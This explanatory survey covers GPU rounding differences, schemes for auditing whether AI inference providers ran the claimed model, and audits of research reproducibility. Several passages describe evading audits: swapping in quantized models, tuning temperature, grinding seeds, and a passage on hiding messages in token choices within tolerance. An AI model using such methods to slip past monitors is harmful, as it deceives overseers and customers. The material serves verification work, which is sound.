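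Qi and colleagues found another exception. They ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with nothing else in the batch and the software's default settings, and three runs in the ordinary mode produced three different texts. The software had selected an attention routine from cuDNN, an Nvidia library. When they switched off both this routine and a reduced-precision number format, the texts became identical. They could not tell which operation inside the routine was responsible. It may have been an atomic add, which would fit Cankaya's rule, but then there would be more routines to avoid than Cankaya's tests suggested. A company that intends to let others rerun its computations should first check that it can repeat them itself on the software it uses.

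### Predicting a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor

Someone who wants to rerun a computation may not own the right GPU. Two projects have shown that an ordinary processor (CPU) can reproduce a GPU's results exactly.

Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called Tensor Cores, and Nvidia reveals only part of how these work. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) worked out the rest by feeding the circuits carefully chosen numbers. To test whether a circuit adds a particular group of numbers first, it gave that group huge values that cancel out and gave the others tiny values. If the circuit does add the group first, the huge values cancel before they are combined with the tiny ones, so the tiny values remain in the result. Otherwise, the tiny values are lost in rounding.

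Badash and colleagues found that GPUs of the A100's generation add a starting value and the first eight products in a sum, then add the next eight products. GPUs of the H100's generation add the starting value and all 16 products in one step, and keep one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. They wrote these rules into a CPU program and tested it on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, and every bit matched the GPUs' results.

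In one of their examples, a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002 gives 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S. This is puzzling because they also report that the two GPU generations add in the same way. The software may have used a different method on each GPU, but they don't say whether it did.

Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication but not attention or complete models. Cankaya's emulator, which also runs only on a CPU, covers both. Besides the Tensor Cores, it has to imitate the GPU's approximate versions of functions such as exponentials. Cankaya measured the GPU's output for every possible input to the exponential function and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. Nvidia's main matrix library also switches among many routines depending on matrix size, so Cankaya catalogued which routines it uses on each type of GPU.

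The emulator exactly reproduced one of the two main parts of a Qwen3-4B layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when these GPUs used an open Nvidia library. For the attention part, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared for a text of 4,000 tokens. It also matched a full run of the 36-layer model on an A100. The main failure was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where the emulator got 37.9% of the values from one matrix multiplication wrong. Nvidia's library had used a secret routine that the emulator did not model.

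These results are strong evidence that GPUs are not inherently random. A program on a different kind of processor predicted tens of millions of values exactly, which would have been impossible if chance had affected them. Some GPU routines do behave randomly, mainly those that use atomic adds, but software can usually avoid them.

### Training runs

Cankaya, Qin and the Hawkeye paper did not test whether complete training runs are repeatable. These runs use more of the operations whose results actually vary. During training, the software works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight, and standard routines for this often use atomic adds.

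DeepSeek removed the main sources of variation from its training software. For attention, each core now adds its results in a separate area of memory, and a later step combines the areas in a fixed order. DeepSeek's model also sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. GPUs used to compete for places in memory when they exchanged these tokens, but the new software fixes the order in advance. This shows that deterministic training routines are practical for a large model, at least for the company that wrote the software.

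Differences in rounding can also harm training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a training program adjusts it to make the better ones more likely. The model often runs on different software when it writes answers than when it is trained, and if the two programs round differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. Xin and colleagues found that with ordinary software, the two programs gave exactly the same probability for only 1.0% to 47.7% of the tokens.

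On a training recipe already known to be unstable, the ordinary run collapsed, and its reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. A run with exactly matching probabilities kept improving and reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse but found that a standard statistical correction also prevented it, so making the bits identical is not the only remedy.

### Models that run on many GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, and the way the GPUs share the work can again change how the additions are grouped. If the GPUs take turns computing whole layers, the results stay the same, which Cankaya confirmed with one, two and four GPUs. If they split the sums inside each layer, a method called tensor parallelism, the results depend on the number of GPUs.

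Zhang, Ding and colleagues explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) that batch-invariant routines don't stop results from changing with the number of GPUs. Changing only that number made Qwen3-8B's accuracy vary by over 4% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The test has 30 problems, so a few changed answers are enough to cause this gap.

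Zhang and colleagues fixed the order of addition across all the GPUs. To sum eight parts, for example, their software always adds parts 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, and then adds those four subtotals in pairs. One GPU can do all of this, or four GPUs can each add one of the first pairs. The grouping is the same either way, so the result is identical to the last bit. The researchers tested groups of up to eight GPUs, while the largest training runs use many thousands, with more kinds of communication between them.

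### Closed services

All these experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't tell customers the batch size, the type of GPU or the software versions behind an answer. A customer who gets two different answers to the same prompt can't tell whether the server was busier or the company updated its software or switched models. Without the weights, the customer can't rerun the computation either.

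Recording the conditions takes little effort, since most of them rarely change and the batch size is a single number. A company could also fix the conditions in advance, as Alves, Stephens and colleagues propose in *EigenAI* (2026), so that an honest rerun has to match the original byte for byte.

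## Tests of ways to audit AI computations that do not repeat exactly

Suppose a company sells answers from a named model whose weights are public. A customer reruns a prompt on another machine and gets a slightly different answer. An auditor has to determine whether the difference comes from harmless rounding, or whether the company has a bug, altered the answer, or ran a cheaper version of the model.

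*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases of such faults. It cites tests by Moonshot AI, which makes the model Kimi K2. Some companies serving that model scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to Moonshot's reference version, on a rough measure of how the model calls outside tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

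A provider can also save money through quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits. A 4-bit version needs about a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit version. Most of its answers look normal, so someone who reads a few of them would rarely notice the switch.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main test, Token-DiFR, relies on how common software picks tokens at random. The software adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can regenerate these numbers exactly, so only the model's scores can differ between the original run and the auditor's.

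The test goes as follows:

1. The provider hands over the prompt, the answer, the seed and the settings.
2. The auditor feeds the whole text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. Because the auditor doesn't write a new answer, an early rounding difference can't send the two texts in different directions. Reading a text this way is also often three to five times as fast as generating it.
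3. At each position, the auditor adds the regenerated random numbers to its own scores and finds the token it would have picked.
4. The auditor calculates how far the provider's token fell short:

gap = (s_expected + T × g_expected) − (s_claimed + T × g_claimed)

5. The auditor caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold.

In the formula, *s* is the auditor's score for a token, *g* is the random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers matter. If both parties pick the same token, the gap is 0. The auditor calibrates the threshold by running the correct model on trusted machines and recording how large the average gap gets when nobody cheats.

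Here is one position with made-up numbers and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Auditor's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| dog | 4.60 | 0.58 | 5.18 |
| fox | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

If the auditor expects "cat" and the provider's answer has "dog", the gap is 0.02, which a tiny rounding difference in one score could explain. If the answer has "fox" instead, the gap is 2.10, which is much harder to explain by rounding. One large gap still proves little, because honest runs occasionally produce large gaps too.

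Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 2,000 prompts each. They report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the auditor, but their detailed results include honest setups below that. These are the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with the auditor using an H200 GPU:

| Provider's setup | Matching tokens | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software | 100% (rounded) | 0.00 |
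| Four H200 GPUs sharing the work | 98% | 0.00 |
| A100 GPU | 97% | 0.02 |
| Different software (Hugging Face) | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit working memory | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 |

The averages leave out tokens that the auditor's settings ruled out. These tokens were more common with the 4-bit model. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model often gives one token nearly all the probability.

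The test needs a lot of text because a cheaper model mostly writes the same tokens as the one it replaces. With batches of 300 tokens, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored worse than an honest run in more than 99.9% of random pairings. This measure is generous because an auditor must also avoid accusing honest providers. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest batches, detection was imperfect at 300 tokens and essentially perfect at 1,000. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8-bit numbers, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

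The shared seed also stops a provider from easily hiding a 4-bit model by lowering the temperature. A simpler test measures only how probable the provider's text is, on average, under the correct model. A 4-bit model tends to write slightly less probable text, but a provider can compensate by lowering the temperature, for example from 1.0 to 0.89. This adjustment made the simpler test almost useless, while Token-DiFR still worked.

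### How mixed hardware weakens the test

In the table above, an honest provider with an A100 has the same average gap as one that secretly uses 8-bit working memory. The honest provider with different software looks worse than the one with 4-bit weights. The auditor must therefore decide which setups to count as honest before choosing a threshold, and counting more setups as honest lets more cheating through.

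Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main calibration for this model because the gaps were too large to treat as noise. With the remaining setups pooled, Token-DiFR still detected 4-bit weights, 8-bit working memory and wrong seeds, but it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change. Mixed hardware hardly affected the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

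A second test, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text because it compares the model's internal values. A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. The provider multiplies this list by a random matrix, which reduces it to a few numbers while roughly preserving distances, and sends the result. The auditor multiplies its own list by the same matrix and measures the difference between the two results. With only two tokens, the test distinguished the 4-bit model from an honestly run one in more than 99.9% of pairings.

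Mixed hardware also increases the amount of data this test needs. For the test to detect 8-bit working memory in Qwen3-30B-A3B with near-perfect accuracy, a provider with an H200 had to send 0.375 bytes per token, while a provider with an A100 had to send 30 bytes, 80 times as much.

Activation-DiFR checks the model's calculations but not how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and send matching values. This wouldn't save any money, since the provider would still have to run the correct model, but it would let the provider tamper with answers. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests where the stakes are high.

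A November 2025 test applied Token-DiFR to five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. The temperature was set to zero, which removes the random numbers, so no seed was needed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older format for presenting prompts to the model, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference but doesn't identify the cause. A dishonest company could also evade this test by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

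### Finding the first disputed step

An auditor can avoid rerunning a whole computation by letting two parties argue about the result and checking only the step on which they disagree. This method, called bisection, is well established for ordinary programs. Truebit and Arbitrum, two systems that move computing work off a blockchain, use versions of it.

Suppose a provider and a challenger run the same program of a million steps and get different outputs. Both have recorded a hash of the computer's memory after every step. They first compare their hashes for step 500,000. If these match, the first difference comes later, so they compare step 750,000 next; otherwise they compare step 250,000. Each comparison halves the range, so after about 20 rounds they have found a single step where they agree on the memory before it and disagree on the memory after it. A referee then runs that one step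 to determine who is wrong.

The search works only if two parties who do a step honestly get exactly the same result. Suppose the challenger's GPU rounds one number differently at step 12, and the provider cheats at step 800,000. The hashes differ from step 12 onwards, so the search ends at step 12. The referee finds that both parties did that step acceptably, and nobody examines step 800,000.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) replace the test for equality with an error limit for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The models they tested have 1,000 to 5,000 operations.

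1. Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations. The owner also runs the model on several types of GPU, records how much each operation's results vary, and publishes three times that variation as the limit.
2. A provider runs the model and posts hashes of the input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
3. A challenger who gets a result outside the limits opens a dispute. The provider divides the operations into consecutive blocks and commits to the values that enter and leave each one.
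4. The challenger reruns the blocks and names the first one whose output is outside its limits. By doing so, the challenger accepts the provider's values for all earlier blocks. They repeat this until one operation is left.
5. A referee checks that operation against a mathematical bound on rounding error. If the result is within the bound, a small committee can rerun the operation and vote on whether it meets the tighter, measured limits.

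The mathematical bound covers the worst case, in which every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. For a sum of *n* numbers it is approximately (*n* − 1) × *u* × (the sum of their sizes), where *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding. With 1,000 numbers of size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 0.06. A bound based on rounding errors partly cancelling out is about 0.0075 and holds with at least 99.93% confidence. Yao and colleagues measured differences between GPUs for two language models and found that they were usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical bounds.

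They then tried to cheat. An attack program made small changes at many operations at once, aiming to make the model choose a different answer while staying within every limit:

| Limit in force | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mathematical bound | up to 58.6% | 0% | up to 12.6% |
| Bound with partial cancelling | 0% | 0% | up to 2.4% |
| Measured limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

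The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. They are given as ranges because some target answers were closer to the original than others. No attack succeeded against the measured limits in 1,250 attempts per model, and the limits caused no false alarms in tests with 1,000 honest inputs. This is good evidence against the kind of attack that Yao and colleagues tried, but a cleverer one might do better. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic. Language models usually run in 16-bit or smaller formats, where results from honest GPUs differ more, so the limits would have to be looser.

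In a dispute, the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model, on top of the rerun that revealed the problem. Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when blocks were split in two each time. Ordinary use became only 0.3% slower.

### Restoring equality by fixing the conditions

EigenAI, a system that Alves and colleagues designed, does not need error limits. The customer's request names the model, the GPU type, the driver and software versions, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed. The provider must use exactly these, so every honest run should return the same bytes.

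The provider encrypts the request and answer and publishes them with a signed receipt containing their hashes. During a set period, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers for an informal check or file a formal challenge. A formal challenge goes to a larger committee, whose members rerun the whole request inside secure hardware to keep the customer's text private. They vote on whether their output matches the provider's byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds say yes, the provider loses money it deposited in advance, and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

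A single honest verifier can detect a false answer, but the penalty depends on the committee's vote. The design assumes that honest verifiers control at least two thirds of the money staked by verifiers. False votes from slightly more than a third of a committee could get an honest provider punished. An honest provider could also fail the check if the request left out a condition that affects rounding.

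EigenAI keeps the comparison simple by restricting which GPUs can be used. A provider that owns several types of GPU can't move a request to whichever is free, and a verifier needs the same type as the provider. TAO lets both use the GPUs they have.

### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

The methods described so far require someone to rerun at least part of the work on comparable hardware. With a cryptographic proof of computation, the provider does extra work so that checking the answer takes little computation. The provider produces a file along with the answer, and it should be practically impossible to make a valid file for a false answer.

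A test for matrix multiplication, published by Freivalds in 1977, shows how checking can be easier than computing. Suppose a provider claims that

```
[1 2]   [5 6]   [19 22]
[3 4] × [7 8] = [43 50]
```

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns of the provider's claimed product. This gives 2 × 19 + 3 × 22 = 104 and 2 × 43 + 3 × 50 = 236. Combining the columns of the second matrix in the same way gives 28 and 38, and multiplying the first matrix by these also gives 104 and 236. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the claimed product would have given 239 instead of 236. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the standard method of multiplying the matrices.

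Proof systems for whole models also rely on random challenges, but they use more elaborate mathematics so that the verifier doesn't need the weights. Rounding would break the exact equations they check, so they generally require converting the model to whole numbers first.

Producing the proofs is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes for each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. For an older system and a 13-billion-parameter model, they give an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days of preparation. Providers can reduce the work by proving only some answers or only parts of an answer.

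### Proving a few answers: IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for companies that keep their model weights secret. The company publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. While answering requests, it stores about 1 kilobyte of data per token on the scores its model produced, and it gives the customer a hash of that data. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, gets the answers, and then demands proof for them.

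For each audited answer, the company recomputes the scores at full precision while following the same tokens, and proves how far the original scores were from the recomputed ones. Guo and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets of token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.1 means that the probability of some group of tokens changed by 10 percentage points. With LLaMA3-70B, differences above 0.1 occurred at 0.017% of steps in honest 16-bit runs, at 1.7% with an 8-bit version, and at 11% with the much smaller LLaMA3-8B in its place.

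The audit flags an answer if too many of its steps have large differences. It flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions. Guo and colleagues consider this sufficient because an auditor can check thousands of answers. They assume that a company that cheats does so on at least 10% of requests and can't tell which requests come from the auditor.

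They saw no false alarms among the honest answers they tested, and they estimate a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 answers. Their experiments were too small to measure such a rate directly, so they extrapolated using a statistical model of rare events.

Ordinary serving slowed by 1% or less. For "proofs", the experiments reran the computation inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which certifies the code it runs, instead of generating cryptographic proofs. The rerun took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer on a GPU. The tested version therefore requires the auditor to trust the processor, although the abstract describes an audit without trusted hardware. Using a cryptographic proof instead would make each audit far slower.

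### Proving a few parts: a 70-billion-parameter run

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide one run of a model into chunks, roughly two per layer. The provider first commits to the values that pass between all the chunks. The verifier then chooses some chunks at random, and the provider proves those and the chunks that connect to the prompt and the answer.

They ran this on Llama-2-70B, which has 163 chunks, with room for only eight tokens of text:

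| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model, once per version | 5.4 hours |
| Running the whole-number version of the model | 13.5 hours |
| Committing to 163 chunks and proving five | 21 minutes |
| Verifying the proof | 46 seconds |

The verifier needed neither a GPU nor the weights. But a server with suitable GPUs would probably rerun eight tokens in less than 46 seconds, so the proof does not yet save time for an auditor who has the weights and the hardware.

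Proving five chunks also provides little evidence about the other 158. Three of the five were chosen at random from 161, so if only one of those 161 was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Proving every chunk is feasible for small models. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks, a full proof took 21 minutes and verification took 17.7 seconds. Proving only seven chunks took under 5 minutes.

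In the measured runs, the software derived the random choice of which chunks to check from the provider's own commitments. A cheating provider could therefore change a commitment slightly and try again until the choice missed the false chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. A real audit needs the random choice to come from an outside source, after the provider has submitted one final set of commitments.

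A valid proof also applies only to the whole-number model. With TinyLlama, this version and the ordinary one agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions, so a customer who paid for the ordinary model would receive a proof about a noticeably different one. If the weights are secret, the proof shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, but not that they are any good. Lim and Yong cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to weights that satisfy the equations with much less computation than advertised. Both authors work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to use the method commercially, but they state these limits plainly.

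### The schemes compared

The last row of this table is the exact recheck that Cankaya tested, which relies on recorded conditions.

| Scheme | What someone reruns | What the auditor must trust | Cost | False alarms | What can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Sampled answers, one pass each | Its copy of the model and the calibration runs | Nothing extra for the provider | 1% of batches, by choice of threshold | Choices between nearly tied tokens; small changes on mixed hardware |
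| TAO | The whole model, then disputed blocks | The published limits and most of the committee | 0.3% slower; a dispute adds 0.39 to 1.24 passes | None on 1,000 inputs | Changes within every operation's limit |
| EigenAI | The whole request, if challenged | Two thirds of the stake, and secure hardware | One rerun per committee member | None if the listed conditions are complete | Anything that leaves the answer's bytes the same |
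| IMMACULATE | Audited answers, at full precision | A secure processor, in the tested version | 1% slower or less; audits take 400 to 900 times as long as answers | Below 1 in 100,000 answers (estimated) | Cheating on a small share of requests |
| Seal, Then Sample | Nothing | The proof system and its setup | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 chunks, 46 seconds to verify | None from rounding | False chunks that nobody selected |
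| Exact recheck | Sampled requests | The records of conditions | One whole number recorded per step, in most cases | None if the records are complete | Anything that leaves the checked bits the same |

### Whether to tolerate small differences

Karvonen and colleagues agree that an exact comparison is simple when the hardware and software are fixed. They expect statistical tests to remain necessary because real services mix GPU types and use custom software, and customers want to compare companies that don't share a setup. A statistical test is also useful when the records are imperfect. If one setting is missing from the records and every bit differs as a result, an exact check reports only a failure, but Token-DiFR can show that the answers are still very close to the right model's.

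Cankaya considers a more hostile situation, such as rival countries checking each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. A provider in that situation may look for ways to cheat that stay within the tolerance and blame any difference on rounding. It could hide messages in its choice of words or run secret work alongside the requests it reports. Cankaya argues that a statistical test can limit such hidden messages but can't eliminate them.

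Whether the slack in an audit matters depends on what the auditor wants to prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose a provider can freely choose between two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, about how often honest runs disagree. Each choice can carry one bit, so a 1,000-token answer can hide 20 bits. That is enough to leak a short password in a few answers, but leaking the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, which take up 16 gigabytes, would require 6.4 billion answers.

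Small deviations may also add up. Yao and colleagues found no sign of this in the models they attacked, but Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir of networks in which errors small enough to pass at every layer together steer the final result. So passing a tolerance check at each step doesn't, in general, guarantee that the answer is right.

Exact checks can require relatively little computing and storage. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens for a large model would keep about three server processors busy for a day, or at least 30 if the processors have to imitate a GPU's rounding. Instead of storing all the model's internal values, the provider can keep a hash of one set from late in the computation, because those values depend on nearly everything before them.

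A provider can still manipulate results even when a rerun matches bit for bit. If the provider chooses the random seed, it can try many seeds and keep the one that gives the answer it wants, and an honest rerun will match. It can do the same with the batch size if nobody else can confirm it. EigenAI prevents the first kind of manipulation by having the customer fix the seed in advance. Batch-invariant software prevents the second, but Cankaya points out that if batch size no longer affects the output, an auditor can't use the output to detect that the provider was processing unreported requests at the same time.

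An overseer who can demand records and fix the seed should require results that match exactly, at least for services that run on one known setup. A customer comparing outside companies will usually have to accept a statistical test, and should calibrate it separately for each type of GPU and software.

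## Audits that rerun published research

Someone who doubts a published study usually has only the data and code that its authors posted, perhaps years ago, and cannot set the conditions of the computation in advance, as a customer of an AI service sometimes can. Several research teams have measured how often those materials are enough to reproduce the published results. Their success rates range from 26% to 94%, mainly because they tried different kinds of papers and defined success differently.

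### Running hundreds of files automatically

The easiest way to audit published research is to download many projects and have a program try to run them all. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, did this with 296 projects from the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their materials. The projects came from psychology and the social sciences and used R, a programming language for statistics.

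The team started with a list of 558 scripts (files of code), but 63 were no longer at their original locations. Of the 264 projects left, 261 had no file recording which software they needed. The team's program therefore read each script to work out which add-on packages it used, installed them in a clean environment, and ran the script. It could not build an environment for 15 projects. It ran 460 scripts from the other 249, and 119 (26%) finished without an error. In 175 projects, no script finished without an error.

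| First error in the script | Share of failed scripts |
|---|---|
| A package was missing | 26.1% |
| A file or folder path was not valid on the new computer | 19.1% |
| The code used data or a function that nothing had loaded | 18.2% |
| A system library would not load | 8.5% |
| A package would not install | 8.2% |
| R could not read a file | 7.9% |
| Other | 12.0% |

A person could fix many of these faults in a minute. For example, a script that begins by opening the folder `C:\Users\john\thesis` will fail on any computer without that folder, but changing one line solves the problem. However, the table shows only the first error in each script, so a repaired script might stop again further down. The program may also have caused some failures by failing to detect packages that a script loaded in an unusual way.

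The 26% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of what a patient person could run, but it could be too high as an estimate of how many published results can be reproduced, because the team didn't compare the output with the papers.

Costa, Barbosa and Cunha (2025), in *A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility*, collected 38 projects from software engineering, databases, AI, medicine, climate research and economics, and tried to run them with eight tools that package code together with its environment. They report that 18 projects worked with at least one tool, a success rate of 47%. Eight of the other 20 were software libraries, plugins or a questionnaire, which don't produce a result to check. Excluding these, 18 of 30 projects worked, or 60%. Three of the 18 worked only in part, because some of their data required a licence that the researchers could not get.

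Of the 12 real failures, six projects lacked their code or data, and six had both but would not run with any of the tools or on the researchers' own computers. Two of those six did not record their Python version, and each of the four versions Costa and colleagues tried was incompatible with some of the packages needed. The other four had conflicts between packages, a missing component, or data in an unexpected format. A saved environment, like the ones Nix keeps, would have prevented most of these problems, but it can't replace missing data.

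Only half of the projects that contained code explained in detail how to run it. One of the eight tools, a website called Whole Tale, became unavailable before the researchers had finished testing.

### What experts could reproduce

Brodeur and colleagues had their teams repair broken paths and install missing packages, which is one reason they could reproduce about 85% of results while the automatic audit got only 26% of scripts to run. The 110 articles they checked, 79 from economics and 31 from political science, appeared in 12 journals in 2022 and 2023. Many of the teams formed at "replication games", one-day events where small groups of researchers each work on a paper from their own field. Including the work before and after these events, teams spent an average of 13 days on a paper, though this varied widely. The unsuccessful 15% were papers that came with only part of their data or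 code, or whose code would not run or gave inconsistent results.

The teams also tested whether results held under other defensible analytical choices. They reanalysed statistically significant estimates (p-value below .05) 2,695 times, and 72% of the new estimates were still significant and in the same direction. The rate was 78% when a team changed the control variables, 64% when it changed which observations to include, and 45% when it changed how the outcome was measured, though only 96 reanalyses did that.

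The other 28% of the original results were not necessarily wrong, because a harmless change can move a p-value from .04 to .06, and the estimate then counts as not robust. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% as large as the original. But teams with more coding experience found lower robustness rates, so Brodeur and colleagues think the overall rate would probably have been below 72% if all the teams had been equally skilled.

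### How journal policies and article selection affect the rate

The 85% applies to an unusually favourable set of papers. All 12 journals require authors to share their data and code, and most employ a data editor who runs the code before publication, so many of the results had already been reproduced once. Most teams also chose their paper from a shortlist, and about a quarter considered how long the work would take. As a result, papers with public data were over-represented. Only 3.6% of teams chose a paper because they doubted its results, which did little to offset this. Brodeur and colleagues warn that their rate may be an "optimistic upper bound".

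In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) examined what journal policies change by comparing three leading political science journals before and after they adopted such policies. The researchers sampled eight quantitative papers per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025, 384 in total, and used an AI system to run the code. They counted a paper as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched the published value after rounding to the published number of decimals.

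The rate, weighted to represent all the quantitative papers in these journals, rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted their transparency rules to 79.8% afterwards. The *American Journal of Political Science*, the first of the three to have outsiders check accepted papers, reached the highest rate, 84.4%. Researchers' habits and other things also changed over those years, so this comparison can't prove that the policies caused the whole increase. Xu and Yang argue that the policies were the main cause, because each journal improved at about the time its own rules changed.

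The policies seem to work mostly by getting authors to post usable files. Of the 147 papers that were not fully reproducible, 109 had no posted materials and 24 depended on restricted data. Among the 251 papers with accessible data and code that could run, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible.

Checking the files before publication also matters, because authors can easily leave something out of the materials they post. *The reliability of replications* reports that when the *American Journal of Political Science* began its checks, the checkers could not reproduce any of the first 15 papers from the materials submitted. They often had to go back to the authors several times.

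### An audit of survey research

Most journals don't check code, and authors often don't share it. The European Social Survey, which interviews people in about 25 countries every two years, is a good place to study the consequences. Its data are public, so when results based on it can't be reproduced, the reason is rarely a lack of access to the survey data.

*Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research* (Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg, 2026) reports the request for code mentioned earlier, to which 35% of authors responded by supplying it. The researchers asked in July 2022 for the code behind articles published between 2015 and 2020, and sent up to three reminders. Of the 727 authors who did not supply code, 439 never replied and 92 were unreachable. Among those who gave a reason, 62 had lost the code and 29 had never saved any. A few saw no need to share it, including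 one who wrote that anybody should be able to get the same results, "the decimal points after the comma included".

Krähmer and colleagues tested that belief under easier conditions, using the authors' code. They randomly chose 100 articles that used regression analysis and Stata, a common statistics program. They listed the 699 numerical results behind the claims in the abstracts and ran the code, making only small repairs and without asking the authors for help.

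- 355 results (51%) were identical to the published ones.
- 182 (26%) were different, although 83 of these were within 10% of the original.
- 162 (23%) did not come back at all.

The last group failed for familiar reasons. Some authors had sent the code for their final analysis but not the code that prepared the data for it. In other cases the relevant calculation was missing from the code, perhaps because the author had sent an early draft. The survey also caused difficulties because its website offers only the latest edition of each round and lets users create custom extracts that have no version number. Krähmer and colleagues had to ask the survey's staff for the older editions.

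Most of the differences were too small to matter to a reader. Of the 182 results that differed, 174 still had the same sign. The published and rerun p-values fell on the same side of .05 in 393 of the 407 cases where the researchers could compare them. The rest crossed .05 in each direction about equally often, so there was no evidence that authors had systematically published stronger results than their code produced.

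Only 35% of authors shared code and 51% of the results then matched, so a reader starting from a published article could exactly reproduce about 18% of results. Earlier audits found similar rates. Krähmer and colleagues collected these rates and report a median of 15% when missing materials count as failures, and 56% when the auditors had everything they needed.

| Audit | Who ran the code | What counted as a success | Success rate |
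|---|---|---|---|
| Saju and colleagues | A program, without repairs | The script finished | 26% of scripts |
| Costa and colleagues | Researchers using eight tools | The project ran with at least one tool | 60% of projects that produce a result |
| Krähmer and colleagues | Experts, with small repairs | The coefficient was identical | 51% of results |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Experts, with small repairs | The published results came back | 85% |
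| Xu and Yang | An AI system, with repairs | Every coefficient in the main regression tables matched | 94% of papers with usable materials |

The gap between 51% and 94% is surprising, since both audits used authors' own code and required matching numbers. Part of it comes from missing data, which Krähmer and colleagues counted as a failure and Xu and Yang left out of the 94%. Without the 162 results for which the rerun returned no result, the match rate in Krähmer and colleagues' survey audit rises to 66%. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects where the code came from. Xu and Yang downloaded files that authors had prepared for publication and that a journal had often tested. Krähmer and colleagues mostly received unpublished files by email, up to seven years after the article appeared.

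### Eighty-five teams and one study

Audits of many papers do not separate failures caused by the materials from failures caused by the people using them. The experiment in *The reliability of replications*, led by Nate Breznau, separates them by giving 85 teams the same study to reproduce and choosing at random which teams received its code. The original study combined survey answers with statistics about the places where respondents lived, so reproducing it took fairly strong coding skills.

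| | Teams with the code | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign and same side of the p-value cutoff | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Same number to two decimals | 76.9% | 48.1% |

Having the code mattered much more for reproducing the exact numbers than for reaching the same conclusions. At least in this study, someone who only wanted to know whether an effect was positive and significant could usually find out without it.

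More puzzlingly, teams with the code failed to match 23.1% of the numbers. They all had the same files, so any differences between teams came from what they did or the software they used. Breznau and colleagues found plain mistakes, differences in procedure, missing steps, different readings of the instructions, and weak knowledge of the method in the teams' work. Results can also differ because another program or version may read the same data file differently.

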